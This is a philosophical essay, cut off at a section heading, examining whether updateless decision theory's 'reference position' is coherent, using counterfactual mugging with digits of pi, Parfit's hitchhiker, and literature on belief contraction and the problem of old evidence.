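# Can updateless decision theory judge policies from a position no one has ever held?

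## Updateless decision theory and the position it judges from

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice on which an agent should follow the policy that looks best from a fixed starting point, even after learning things that make the prescribed act look bad. According to the online chronology *Timeline of decision theory*, Wei Dai proposed it in August 2009 on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality, in a post that did not yet use the name. UDT is best known for its verdicts on puzzles in which someone predicts the agent's choice. Those verdicts depend on which beliefs, gaps in knowledge and values the starting point includes. In some of these puzzles, nobody, including the agent, ever had the required combination, so it is unclear whether "best from that position" has a definite meaning.

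*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) describes decision theory as "a formal framework for how agents should make choices under uncertainty". In the standard approach, the agent compares acts by their expected utility. For each act, she multiplies the probability of each way the world might be by the utility she would get there (a number for how much she values the result), then adds up the products. A policy is a rule that covers every situation the agent might find herself in. For example, "take an umbrella if the forecast is for rain, otherwise leave it" is a policy, while taking the umbrella this morning is an act.

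Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, call causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) the leading contenders. Under CDT, the agent chooses the act with the best expected effects. She gives no weight to good things that the act correlates with but does not cause. Under EDT, she chooses the act with the best expected outcome given that she performs it. An act can then be worth choosing because it is good evidence about something already settled.

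CDT and EDT recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she foresaw that the agent would also take an open box containing $1,000. A follower of CDT takes both boxes, since the contents no longer depend on what she chooses. A follower of EDT takes only the closed box, since people who do that nearly always find it full. Both are updateful, meaning that they update on all their evidence and then rank their options by the resulting probabilities, whereas a follower of UDT ranks options without updating first.

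### The definition

Let *w* range over the possible worlds, let P(*w*) be the prior, meaning the probability that the starting point gives to *w*, and let U(*w*, π) be the utility of the way *w* goes if the agent follows policy π. UDT selects the policy π with the highest value of

Σ P(*w*) · U(*w*, π), summed over all *w*,

and the agent does whatever that policy prescribes for the situation she is in. P stays the same however much she learns. The combination of beliefs, ignorance and values that supplies P and U is the reference position.

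Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, formulated this by treating possible worlds as programs and the agent as a subroutine that receives a string of memories and sensory data and returns a string that encodes a decision. The subroutine never sets the probability of any world to zero. A world in which it never receives the present input, and which does not otherwise depend on its output, contributes the same amount whichever output it returns. The 2009 version chose an output for one input at a time. Dai revised it in February 2010 so that the agent first picks the best complete mapping from inputs to outputs and only then looks up her own input. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the two versions formally as UDT1 and UDT1.1, and the formula above corresponds to the second.

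An updateless agent still uses evidence, despite the name. One of Dai's examples is an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and a logarithmic rule scores her accuracy. The best policy, judged before the first draw, is to state the proportion of red among the remaining balls, which is also what an updateful agent would do.

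There is a general reason for the agreement. Group the worlds by the observation *e* that the agent makes in them, and suppose that the utility of each world depends only on what the policy prescribes for the observation made in that world. The sum then splits into

Σ P(*e*) · [ Σ P(*w* | *e*) · U(*w*, π(*e*)) ],

with the outer sum over observations and the inner one over worlds. The agent can maximise each bracket separately, and each bracket is just the expected utility that an updateful agent computes after seeing *e*. So UDT and updateful choice come apart only when the way one world goes depends on what the agent would do on an observation that she makes in a different world. Predictors create that kind of dependence.

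### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example comes from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an imaginary being who is perfectly honest and an excellent predictor, has tossed a fair coin. It landed tails, and Omega asks the agent for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, provided it predicted that she would pay on tails. Paying now gains her nothing. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing.

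The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a version that raises the stakes and replaces the coin with a digit of pi. Omega does not know whether the X-th digit is even or odd, and it commits to a plan before finding out. If the digit is odd, Omega will ask the agent for $1,000. If the digit is even, Omega will give her $1,000,000, provided it predicts she would have paid had the digit been odd. The digit turns out to be odd, and Omega asks her for the money.

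Let *p* be the probability that the reference position gives to "even". A policy of refusing yields nothing either way. If Omega predicts perfectly, a policy of paying has the expected value

*p* × $1,000,000 − (1 − *p*) × $1,000,

which is positive when *p* is greater than 1/1001. At *p* = 1/2 it comes to $499,500. Omega does not need to be perfect either: if it predicts correctly only 60 per cent of the time, whichever policy the agent has, the threshold rises to 1/201. So the exact prior hardly matters here, as long as "even" keeps a little probability. For the agent whom Omega is asking, however, *p* is 0, and paying is worth minus $1,000.

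An agent who pays when a coin lands tails might say that she does it for versions of herself on other branches of reality, where the coin landed heads. It is much harder to say this when the outcome depends on a digit of pi, because the other branches would need to be ones where pi has a different digit. The digit also makes the prior harder to justify. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009), a reply to Nesov's post, raised the question of where the one-half in the calculation comes from. For a coin, one can at least answer that the coin was fair. The digit could only be odd, so a probability of one-half can only describe the beliefs of someone who has not worked it out.

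### A case in which someone did hold the position

Parfit's hitchhiker has nearly the same structure. A traveller without money is dying of thirst in the desert. A driver who predicts people almost perfectly will take her to the city only if he foresees that she will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to him. He cannot make her pay once they arrive. A follower of CDT or EDT would keep the money in the city because she has already been rescued. The driver almost always foresees this and leaves her in the desert. A follower of UDT pays, because in the desert a policy of paying meant life at a cost of $1,000 and a policy of refusing meant near-certain death.

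Here the traveller really held the reference position. An hour earlier, she knew the driver's terms, did not know whether he would rescue her, and wanted what she wants now. Whether or not she should pay, if she does, she is deferring to her own earlier judgment.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) bases its account of updatelessness on this model. On this account, the agent who pays in the city is loyal to a commitment that her past self made or would have made. This fits the hitchhiker very well but the mugging badly, because, as Nesov stressed, the agent hears about Omega's game only after the toss and never had an occasion to commit herself. The essay's remedy is a blanket commitment, made once and in advance, to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. Its author concedes that the meaning of "good to have precommitted to" still needs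 working out. A blanket commitment doesn't settle which beliefs should determine what counts as good.

### The price of paying

The best-known objection to both payments is that they violate a principle MacAskill (2019) calls Guaranteed Payoffs in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. If an agent is certain which state of nature she is in and what each action would give her, she should take the action with the highest utility. MacAskill argues that expected utility is a tool for handling uncertainty, so nobody needs it when there is no uncertainty. The agent facing Omega knows that the digit is odd, that paying costs her $1,000 and that refusing costs nothing, so she violates the principle if she pays. The hitchhiker also violates it by paying at the cash machine.

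MacAskill aimed the principle at functional decision theory (FDT), a name Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares introduced in 2017 for theories of UDT's general kind. His own case is harsher than the mugging. An agent must take one of two boxes. The right one costs $100. The left one is free, but the agent knows it holds a bomb. A long-dead predictor, wrong once in a trillion trillion predictions, put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would take the right box. Judged from before the prediction, a policy of taking the left box saves $100 at a 1 in 10²⁴ risk of burning to death, which is a good bargain for anyone who values avoiding that death at less than $10²⁶. By this reasoning, the agent should take the left box, even though she knows she will burn to death.

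Some Bayesians would object that nobody is ever entirely certain of an empirical fact. MacAskill answers that one can restate the principle for near-certainty. This seems right, because being only 99.99 per cent certain of the bomb makes it no more attractive.

The other side's best evidence is how the agents fare. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. Wolfgang Schwarz, an academic decision theorist, argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the rational choice is to take both, since that guarantees an extra $1,000. He grants that almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million dollars, while most who take both leave with $1,000. Both sides accept these facts but disagree about whether rationality is a property of the act, given what the agent can see, or of the policy, judged from before she could see it. Part of that disagreement may be verbal, since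 all parties think it is good to be the sort of person whom the driver rescues.

Guaranteed Payoffs kept an agent from knowingly throwing money away, whatever else she got wrong. Anyone who sides with the policy gives up that safeguard, so their judgment of policies depends entirely on what the reference position contains.

### Which position?

One proposal is that the agent should judge as she would have before she learned the awkward fact. Carlsmith challenges defenders of this proposal to say how far back she should go.

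A week earlier, the agent in Nesov's version does not know how the coin will land, as the calculation requires, but she has not heard of the deal either, and other deals may seem just as likely to her. A reader of Nesov's post invented one in which a being called No-mega gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If *q* is the probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega, a policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − *q*) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth *q* × $10,000, so paying is better only while *q* is below 99/299, or about a third. An agent who thought the two beings equally likely should have planned to refuse.

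So the argument for paying needs a position that includes the deal and excludes the outcome. Rewinding may never reach one. Suppose that the digit in question is the fifth decimal of pi, a 9, and that the agent learned it at school, long before she heard of Omega. At every moment of her life she either knew the digit or did not know the deal, and for most of her childhood both were true. (Omega did once know the plan without knowing the digit. But that was a state of Omega's mind, with the rest of Omega's knowledge and aims in it.)

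Rewinding further makes the problem worse. The agent may have belonged as a child to a religion she has since rejected, and it is hard to see why she should bind herself to the policies that looked good to her then. We could imagine a far more intelligent version of the child, but we would have to stipulate what that child knows and what she has forgotten. If we rewind past her birth, the only position left is that of an imaginary soul waiting for a life. Carlsmith asks whether such a soul knows basic logic, and what probability it assigns to being born into a world where 2 + 2 = 5.

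People who work on these theories share the worry. Abram Demski, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), discussed it with Carlsmith and others in a conversation that Bensinger (2021) published as *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*. Demski said a basic problem with UDT is that nobody has specified which prior to use or how much information to leave out. He doubted that real agents have a prior at all, rather than a series of only partly coherent belief states. He also said it was reasonable to think that updatelessness is doomed, and that anyone who wants to pay Omega must find another way to reach that result.

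### Four questions about coherence

Someone who asks whether such a position is coherent may be asking any of four questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

One test of the position is whether its beliefs and values are consistent. Knowing the deal but not how the coin fell clearly passes. Knowing the axioms of arithmetic but not the digit is a harder case, because the axioms determine the digit, and in standard probability theory anything that follows from a certainty is also certain.

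A consistent description of a position can still be indeterminate, because it can fit many different states of mind. "The agent, minus her knowledge of the digit" does not specify a value for *p*. This is harmless in the mugging, since any value above 1/1001 gives the same answer. The value of *q* matters more, because a modest shift in the probability of No-mega turns paying into refusing.

An agent needs a reason to act on this position's beliefs. A stranger's beliefs might be consistent and fully determinate, but that would give the agent no reason to act on them instead of her own. The hitchhiker can at least say that she made the judgment herself. The agent facing Omega cannot, so she needs some other reason, one strong enough to outweigh a sure loss.

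It is unclear whether anyone can work out a policy from this position. Dai's original proposal relied on a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to estimate what would follow from each output, and he left its workings as an open problem. Critics of FDT raise related objections. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory*, thinks that theory is too underspecified to yield real recommendations. MacAskill argues that there is no fact about which algorithm a physical process runs, and hence none about which predictors depend on the agent's choice. These objections concern U(*w*, π), the estimate of how a world goes under a policy, so the difficulty would remain even if everyone agreed on the prior.

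The calculation fits on one line when there are two possible digits and one predictor, but it is hard even to begin for a soul about to enter a random world. Such a soul might favour paying the driver in the desert, or it might equally favour never getting into his car, to discourage its younger self from careless trips into deserts.

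## Finding out whether anyone held the position, and rebuilding it if not

It helps to check whether the agent ever held the reference position before arguing about what it should contain. The check starts with two lists. The first is what the position must include, which is the set-up of the problem. In counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, the set-up is Omega's plan, its skill as a predictor and the sums at stake. The second is what the position must leave out, which is the outcome (the digit is odd) and anything that would reveal it. The next step is to search the agent's past for a time when she knew the set-up but was still unsure of the outcome.

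Let Pₜ be her probabilities at time *t*, S the set-up, and E the outcome. We are looking for a time *t* at which Pₜ(S) was 1, or close to it, and Pₜ(E) was strictly between 0 and 1.

### Held, recombined and stipulated positions

The hitchhiker held the position herself, in the desert an hour ago, so she only has to remember what she thought then to find out what it contains.

It fails for the agent who learned at school that the fifth decimal of pi is 9 and hears of Omega only today. Suppose she was ten when she learned it. Her beliefs at nine can still supply the right combination, if we condition them on the set-up:

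P\*(*x*) = P₉(*x* | S) = P₉(*x* and S) / P₉(S).

This is a recombined position. Nobody ever held it, but all its probabilities come from a belief state that somebody did hold. (Here the digit can pass for an ordinary fact that she had not looked up, although mathematics settles it.)

The formula requires P₉(S) to be positive, but few nine-year-olds have beliefs about perfect predictors who bet on digits of pi. A weaker condition is often enough. If the child thought that strangers' plans have no bearing on the digits of pi, then S and the digit were independent for her, and P₉(even | S) equals P₉(even) whatever P₉(S) was. She probably did think this, or would have said so if asked. If we rely on what she would have said, though, we are starting to add to her beliefs as well as report them.

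Sometimes no past belief state will serve, for one of two reasons. One agent may have been certain of the 9 for as long as she has had beliefs about numbers, perhaps because her parents sang her the digits of pi as a lullaby. Conditioning cannot remove that certainty, because if P(E) = 1, then P(E | S) = 1 for every S with positive probability. Another agent may have learned the digit late but never conceived, until today, of a being that predicts choices and bets on decimals. Her old belief state assigned S no probability, not even zero, so she cannot condition on S. Coming to conceive of a new possibility is called awareness growth, and it is different from learning whether a known possibility is true. For both agents, someone must stipulate the position and set its contents by principle.

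So the kind of position a puzzle calls for can depend on who faces it, even if Omega gives the lullaby child and the schoolchild the same speech. It also depends on what Omega gambles on. In the original version with a coin, almost everyone can use the easiest sort of recombined position, in which the agent takes her beliefs from just before the toss and adds the set-up. Those beliefs are recent, so she need not worry that she is relying on a nine-year-old's view of the world.

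### The wrong sentence to condition on

The recombined position is easy to get wrong, because S is not quite what the agent learned today. She learned that Omega is asking her for $1,000, and worked out the rest from that. A careful Bayesian, used to conditioning on her total evidence, might well put "Omega is asking me for $1,000" into the formula instead of S.

Suppose the child gave a probability of one in a million to Omega someday running this game with her, split evenly between the digit being even and the digit being odd. Given "Omega will run this game", the probability of "even" is 0.0000005 / 0.000001 = 0.5. But Omega asks for money only if the digit is odd, so the child gave no probability to "Omega asks me for money and the digit is even". Given "Omega asks me for money", the probability of "even" is therefore 0. Both calculations condition the same child's probabilities, but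 a policy of paying is worth $499,500 by the first and minus $1,000 by the second.

Less blatant sentences cause trouble too. Suppose that Omega delivers the million in person. It then visits the agent on an odd digit, to ask for money, and on an even digit only if it predicted that she would have paid. "Omega will visit me" sounds neutral. But let *r* be the probability that the child gave to growing up to be someone who pays, and suppose she thought this independent of the digit. Then

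P(even | visit) = 0.5*r* / (0.5*r* + 0.5) = *r* / (1 + *r*).

At *r* = 1/4 this is 1/5, and paying is still the better policy as judged from the position. Once *r* is below 1/1000, the result falls below 1/1001, the break-even point for paying, and refusing is better. A child who was very sure that she would never pay Omega would thus give her adult self a reason not to pay. We are supposed to use the position to judge that policy, so her guess about which policy she would have should not affect the odds on a digit of pi.

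One precaution is to state the set-up as a fact about Omega's plan, which holds whatever the digit is, and then to check whether the sentence was equally likely on either outcome under the old belief state. If it was, conditioning on it does not change the probability of the outcome. A sentence that fails this check can still be legitimate. For example, some versions of the game include "The coin is weighted nine to one towards tails" in the set-up, and this ought to change the odds. But the person specifying the position should be able to explain why such a sentence changes them.

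### Forgetting is not learning in reverse

Going back to the agent's childhood is awkward, and for the lullaby child it is useless. We might instead start with the agent's present beliefs and remove the outcome, E, from them. Learning E took her from some prior to those beliefs, so perhaps she can reverse the update.

She can't, or at least she can't do it with her present beliefs alone. Let Q be those beliefs, with Q(E) = 1, and suppose that P is a prior that turns into Q on learning E. The ordinary rule for splitting a probability into cases gives

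P(*x*) = P(E) · P(*x* | E) + P(not-E) · P(*x* | not-E).

By assumption P(*x* | E) is Q(*x*). Write *w* for P(not-E) and R for the beliefs that P has conditional on not-E. Then

P = (1 − *w*)Q + *w*R.

Conversely, for any *w* from 0 up to but not including 1, and any belief state R that rules E out, someone who starts from the resulting mixture and learns E ends up at exactly Q. So many different earlier belief states lead to Q, and Q doesn't show which one was hers. Conditioning Q on not-E doesn't recover R, because that means dividing zero by zero.

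Whether to pay Omega can depend on the missing numbers. The policy of paying is worth $499,500 at *w* = 0.5, but at *w* = 0.0005 it is worth $500 − $999.50, a loss of $499.50. Two people with identical beliefs today could "forget" the digit in these two ways and end up with opposite policies.

R matters as well. If *w* stays at 0.5 and *s* is the probability, according to R, that Omega would have kept its side of the bargain, paying is worth $500,000*s* − $500, which is positive only if *s* is above 1/1000. Q does not settle *s*, even though the agent is certain that if the digit is even, Omega rewards predicted payers. Logicians count a plain "if … then" sentence as true whenever its first half is false, so her certainty that the digit is odd is enough to make her certain of that sentence, and equally certain that if the digit is even, Omega rewards nobody. She needs a belief about Omega's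 plan that still holds in worlds where the digit is even. Requiring the position to include the plan provides this, because it forces R to give S a probability of 1, but it does not fix *w*.

She could get an R by admitting that she is not entirely certain, but I doubt anyone would want it. If Q(E) is 0.9999, then Q does have beliefs conditional on not-E, and she can calculate R from them. But for someone who has learned the digits of pi, the worlds in which the fifth decimal is even are mostly worlds in which her teacher was wrong, the textbooks share a misprint or her memory is failing. The mugging requires the state of mind of someone who never looked the digit up, and such a person has no special reason to distrust textbooks.

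The same mixture appears in formal work on giving up beliefs. Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues (2015), in *Probabilistic Belief Contraction Using Argumentation*, take it from Peter Gärdenfors's work of the 1980s. To stop believing *h*, an agent mixes her present belief state with the state she would reach by coming to believe not-*h*. They note that the choice of proportions is an open problem that the literature has largely ignored. They propose setting the proportions by an imaginary debate, in which one party argues for *h* from the present beliefs and the other argues against it from the revised ones. An argument is as strong as its premises are probable, and the stronger the case for *h*, the more weight the present state gets. They assume that some other mechanism supplies the revised state, so R remains open.

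This may suit someone who wants to suspend judgment on a belief that has been challenged, but it seems wrong for an updateless agent. If the agent knows the digit from three textbooks and a calculator, the debate will strongly favour "odd". But how well she knows it today has no bearing on what someone who had not looked it up would think.

Removing a belief does not always leave an agent less certain overall. Olsson, in *Can Information Theory Help Us Remove Outdated Beliefs?*, shows that Gärdenfors's axioms for probabilistic contraction allow her uncertainty, measured by entropy, to fall. For example, in the mixture formula, let Q spread its probability evenly over eight worlds, which gives 3 bits of entropy. Let R put all its probability on a single world, and set *w* at 0.9. The mixture has about 0.77 bits. The agent has forgotten that the digit is odd, but she now gives probability 0.9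 to one world in which it is even. Olsson proposes an extra axiom to prevent such gains in certainty.

### What the fact leaves behind

So far the outcome has been a single proposition that one could remove on its own, but real beliefs are more interconnected. Suppose the agent also knows that the sixth decimal of pi is 2 and that the fifth and sixth decimals add up to 11. If she removes only "the fifth decimal is 9", she can immediately work it out again from the other two beliefs.

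Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson developed the AGM model, still the standard account of removing a belief, in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). It treats a belief state as a set of sentences, without probabilities. To remove a sentence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), one finds the largest subsets of the agent's beliefs that do not imply it. With just the three sentences about decimals, there are two such subsets. One keeps the sixth decimal and gives up the sum, and the other does the reverse. The full model includes everything that follows from her beliefs, so there are many more candidates. Choosing just one would lose the least information, but it has implausible consequences. A selection function therefore picks the best candidates, and the agent keeps the beliefs they all share.

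Logic does not determine the selection function. Gärdenfors suggested that it should reflect entrenchment, meaning how useful a belief is in inquiry, so that an agent gives up a stray fact before a law of nature. That is a sensible guide, but an entrenchment ranking is information about the agent beyond what she believes. So, much as with *w* and R, her present beliefs do not determine which of them remain when she gives one up.

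The AGM standard is also too lenient for an updateless agent. It requires only that the remaining beliefs not imply the outcome, but a belief can be strong evidence for the outcome without implying it. Suppose she drops the digit, the sum and the sixth decimal but keeps a memory of getting full marks for writing "odd" in a test. If that memory is 10,000 times more likely when the digit is odd than when it is even, it lowers the probability of "even" from 1/2 to 1/10,001. That is well below the threshold for paying, so keeping the memory reverses the policy.

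So the traces have to go too, which changes the mixture. One of the AGM rules, Recovery, requires that an agent who removes a belief and then puts it back regain everything she lost. The mixture formula satisfies its own version of this rule, since conditioning on E restores Q exactly. But Recovery is the most disputed rule in the field, and the encyclopedia gives an example of why. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. On hearing that the book is a novel, she stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. Later a reliable source tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. She should believe this without going back to believing in the son and the daughter, because she can no longer rely on the book.

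An agent who forgets both the digit and her school test is in a similar position. If someone then tells her "odd", she gets the digit back but not the memory of the test, and she has to relearn both to return to Q. If T stands for all the traces, the formula still holds with "E and T" in place of E. Now *w* is the probability that E and T are not both true, and R is any belief state that rules out their conjunction. R therefore has to cover the worlds where the digit is odd and she never found out, as well as those where it is even. The probability of "even" is now *w* · R(even), so the one number needed for the mugging depends on both *w* and R.

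### Subtracting a belief, or imagining that one never acquired it

Perhaps we can reconstruct the position. "Without the digit" might mean her present beliefs with the digit removed, or what she would have believed had she never learned it. The second reading has an advantage because it seems to concern a matter of fact, which a sufficiently detailed biography could settle.

Philosophers of science have already tested this idea in their work on the problem of old evidence. On the standard Bayesian account, evidence E supports a theory H when P(H | E) is greater than P(H). Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, pointed out that this fails for evidence that everyone already has. When Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity explained the drift in Mercury's orbit, astronomers had known about the drift for more than half a century. The drift's probability was already 1 or close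 to it, so P(H | E) was practically equal to P(H). By the formula, the drift gave the theory practically no support, but physicists thought it supported the theory strongly.

The natural repair is to use the probability the scientist would have given E if she had not known it. Glymour agrees that this works for coins, since someone who has just seen two heads and a tail can go back to what she expected before the tosses. He doubts that it works for Mercury. Leverrier calculated the drift in Mercury's orbit in the middle of the nineteenth century, and Newcomb got a substantially higher figure around 1890. But both men had cut off an infinite series without proving that it converged, so the anomaly might have been a mathematical error. Doolittle confirmed Newcomb's value by a different method in 1912. Confidence in the drift grew by stages and may have fallen at times, so no single moment counts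 as the time before it was known. The coin and digit versions of counterfactual mugging differ in much the same way. The agent can return to an obvious earlier state in the coin version, but may have none to return to if she half learned the digit, forgot it and learned it again.

Glymour also asks how far back to go. Suppose that astronomers had measured the bending of starlight by the sun in 1900. A later physicist who wants to know how much this supports relativity might put herself in the nineteenth century, but if she took on the theoretical prejudices of the period as well, she would have expected the bending anyway. He does work out a procedure that keeps the probabilities consistent. If H(*e*) is the degree of belief that the agent would have had in the evidence *e* during the relevant period, her adjusted beliefs are

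P′(*x*) = H(*e*) · P(*x* | *e*) + (1 − H(*e*)) · P(*x* | not-*e*).

This is the mixture again, with *w* taken from history and R from her present conditional beliefs. If she is fully certain of *e*, the last term is undefined, so the procedure works only if she still has a little doubt about *e*. Glymour does not believe that scientists reason this way, since most have never studied the history that would supply H(*e*).

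Eells's *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990) adds two cases in which asking what one would have believed without the evidence fails. In one, nobody would have thought of the theory without the evidence. In the other, knowing the evidence once saved the scientist's life, so without it she would be dead and have no degrees of belief. Both problems also arise with Omega. If the agent took up puzzles about predictors only because she had enjoyed memorising pi, then removing her knowledge of the digit also removes her knowledge of the game. If she once escaped from a locked room because she knew the code was 14159, then without knowing the digit she would not be alive to play.

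Subtraction handles these cases better. It lets her keep the escape and drop the digit, though she must then also drop her memory of what she typed. Colin Howson defended a similar approach to old evidence, which removes the evidence E from a scientist's background knowledge and considers how much she would change her mind if she learned it now. As Jan Sprenger recounts in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (2014), Charles Chihara objected in 1987 that if background knowledge includes everything that follows from it, removing E alone is not enough, since the rest may still imply it. The example of the two decimals and their sum has the same problem. Howson replied in *The 'old evidence' problem* (1991) that such objections are easily dissolved. Sprenger sympathises with the general approach but still finds the subtracted belief state rather indefinite, even when everyone agrees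 that the evidence supports the theory. Eva and Hartmann report in *On the Origins of Old Evidence* (2019) that all the solutions so far have drawbacks and none is definitive.

Part of this debate does not apply to updateless agents. Pregel (2023) argues that a belief state with the old evidence artificially removed cannot explain how a new insight raised scientists' confidence when they already knew that evidence. An updateless agent has no such rise in confidence to explain, so she can ignore this objection. But while it may be enough for a scientist to know that the evidence favours the theory, the agent needs actual numbers, or at least a range of them, because she has to calculate expected utilities.

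Eells also describes a cleaner way to subtract, which he credits to Brian Skyrms. It starts with an initial probability function Pr₀ and a list of everything the agent has learned since. To remove one item, the agent conditions Pr₀ on all the others. This can give a different result from going back in time. In an example Eells uses for a related point, a hypothesis has probability 0.5 at first, 0.7 given E, 0.9 given F and 0.8 given both. An agent who has learned both and returns to the moment before she learned E gets 0.5 if E came first and 0.9 if F came first. If she instead conditions Pr₀ on everything except E, she gets 0.9 in either case.

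This is the recombined position in its most general form. The schoolchild's version conditioned an old belief state on the set-up alone, which left the agent with a nine-year-old's knowledge of everything else. Skyrms's method lets her put back whatever else she has learned, as long as none of it reveals the outcome. To use it she needs Pr₀, which Eells says "need not be actual". If it is not actual, someone has to make it up, and the position is then a stipulated one.

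### Whether there was a prior to begin with

Whether anyone held the position depends partly on whether real agents have a prior. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Abram Demski doubts that they do, and thinks they may instead have a series of partly coherent belief states. Scott Garrabrant, his colleague at MIRI, says in the same exchange that all agents have "weird non-Bayesian epistemics".

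If they are right, the problem is worse than a faded memory of Pr₀. Suppose that at age nine the agent would have given an interviewer three probabilities: 0.002 that a being like Omega will someday play this game with her, 0.0015 that it will and the digit is even, and 0.0015 that it will and the digit is odd. The last two should sum to the first, but they sum to 0.003, an error few people of any age would notice without writing the numbers down. Conditioning on the game gives "even" and "odd" a probability of 0.75 each. Someone could repair this by scaling both down to 0.5, or by keeping one at 0.75 and lowering the other to 0.25. Each repair yields a different position, and the child's beliefs do not favour any of them.

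Demski accepts forgetting some things on purpose. In the same exchange, Nick Beckstead asks how to estimate how many extra votes come with one's own in a presidential election. Demski answers that he would look at how strongly his decision correlates with other people's, and then at how that correlation changes "if we forget 'some' relevant information". He calls this ad hoc updatelessness and says it usually raises the correlation a lot. The scare quotes around "some" are his. He has no rule for which information to forget and does not claim to have one.

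A sequence of half-coherent belief states may still be good enough for some purposes. The hitchhiker's beliefs in the desert were surely inconsistent in places, as everybody's are. But she had an opinion about what would happen to her if the driver foresaw that she would refuse to pay, and the choice of policy depended on that question. Her confusion about other things does no harm, and even this opinion could have been quite inaccurate without changing the answer. The nine-year-old had no opinion about Omega. If we derive one by dividing one of her tiny, careless probabilities by another, it is hard to say that she ever held it.

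## Why a position nobody held should govern a choice

Even if someone fills in every missing number the calculation needs, including one-half for "even" and near-certainty that Omega keeps its word, the agent who knows that the digit is odd still needs a reason to act on those numbers because, unlike the hitchhiker, she can't say that they were once her own.

*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) asks what could persuade someone who was not born updateless to act as if she were. Telling her that UDT requires the payment won't help, so the reason has to start from attitudes she already has. The post considers a standing commitment, concern for worlds other than her own, the suspicion that she is inside the predictor's simulation, and the failure of every rival theory. It tests each on an agent who is "born into" the problem, meaning that she knows how the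 coin or the digit came out before she has a chance to commit.

### A commitment has a date

An agent who follows some updateful theory X, such as CDT or EDT, realises that she may one day face a counterfactual mugging, and that by X's own standards she would do well to commit now to paying. She can't list every such problem in advance, so she makes a blanket commitment to do, in any problem that comes up, what she would now commit to if she knew about that problem. The post calls the resulting agent Son of X.

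This commitment gives authority to one kind of position that nobody held. Suppose the agent makes it at thirty, having never imagined a being like Omega, and loses Omega's coin toss at forty. She then takes her beliefs at thirty, adds the set-up, and finds that paying was the better policy. She never held this recombined position, but she agreed in advance to be governed by it.

She can bind her later self only on the basis of what she believed when she committed. She pays if Omega gambles on the trillionth decimal of pi, which she had not looked up at thirty, but refuses if it gambles on the fifth, which she learned at ten, because her beliefs at thirty gave "even" a probability of 0. Her beliefs at nine would have favoured paying, but at thirty she had no reason to bind herself to them, since by then a plan to pay in games about the fifth decimal was a plan to lose $1,000 whenever one came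 up. *Disentangling* concludes that Son of X is relatively unproblematic, but that it cannot justify ignoring anything the agent knew when she committed. If Omega reaches her before she has committed, she has no reason of this kind to pay.

The date of Omega's prediction matters too. Suppose Omega studied the agent and made its prediction when she was twenty, ten years before her commitment. Let *z* be the probability that it predicted payment. A follower of CDT thinks nothing she does at thirty can change *z*. A policy of paying is worth 0.5*z* × $10,000 − $50 and refusing is worth 0.5*z* × $10,000, so refusing is $50 better whatever *z* is. A follower of EDT may think that committing to pay is evidence about the sort of person Omega studied. If the commitment raises *z* by more than one percentage point, paying is better. Son of CDT therefore refuses in this case, while Son of EDT may pay.

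Elias Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) treats paying as loyalty to one's past self and relies on the same sort of blanket commitment. Schmied thinks that making this commitment as soon as possible is good by definition. That seems right for facts the agent has yet to learn, but a commitment that covered the fifth decimal would be bad by her own standards at thirty.

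It is also unclear what loyalty would mean without a past self who made the commitment. The nine-year-old did exist, and people can be loyal to someone who never asked them for anything, as when they do what they think a dead parent would have wanted. But the child had no view about Omega. If the agent asks instead what would serve the child's interests, the child presumably hoped to grow up with more money, and paying doesn't help with that. Loyalty favours paying only if it means loyalty to the policy the child would have chosen before she learned the digit, and it is unclear why the agent should respect a choice based on that ignorance. The lullaby child always knew the digit, so she doesn't even have an ignorant past self to whom the agent could be loyal.

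Schmied accepts that prior commitment doesn't cover every case. In *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* he describes a blackmailer, again called Omega, who threatens to publish an embarrassing secret unless the victim pays $100. Omega loses a little by making the threat, so it threatens only people it predicts will pay. Everyone agrees that it is wise to become, in advance, someone who refuses. But this gives no clear guidance to a victim who has never thought about it, or to an AI system that receives the threat the moment it comes into existence. Schmied thinks that justifying refusal in such cases requires a metaphysical claim. The claim might be that there are other branches of reality in which the agent escapes the threat by being a refuser. It might be that refusing makes the branch with the threat impossible, so that something else happened instead. Or it might be that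 the agent is really an abstract computation whose output determines whether Omega makes a threat at all.

Nate Soares defends the idea of making one's own branch impossible. He denies that people like him turn down a guaranteed gain when they pay the driver. If the driver predicts perfectly, nobody stands at the cash machine and refuses. An agent who imagines doing so is imagining a contradiction, and Soares thinks she should imagine dying in the desert instead. He grants that a critic could call this metaphysically wrong. Even if he is right about the driver, the argument does not carry over to counterfactual mugging. When the coin lands tails, Omega asks everyone for $100, including people it knows will refuse, so an agent can hear the request and keep her money without contradicting anything in the story. Justifying payment therefore requires giving weight to a world in which the coin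 landed heads.

### Caring about the other branch

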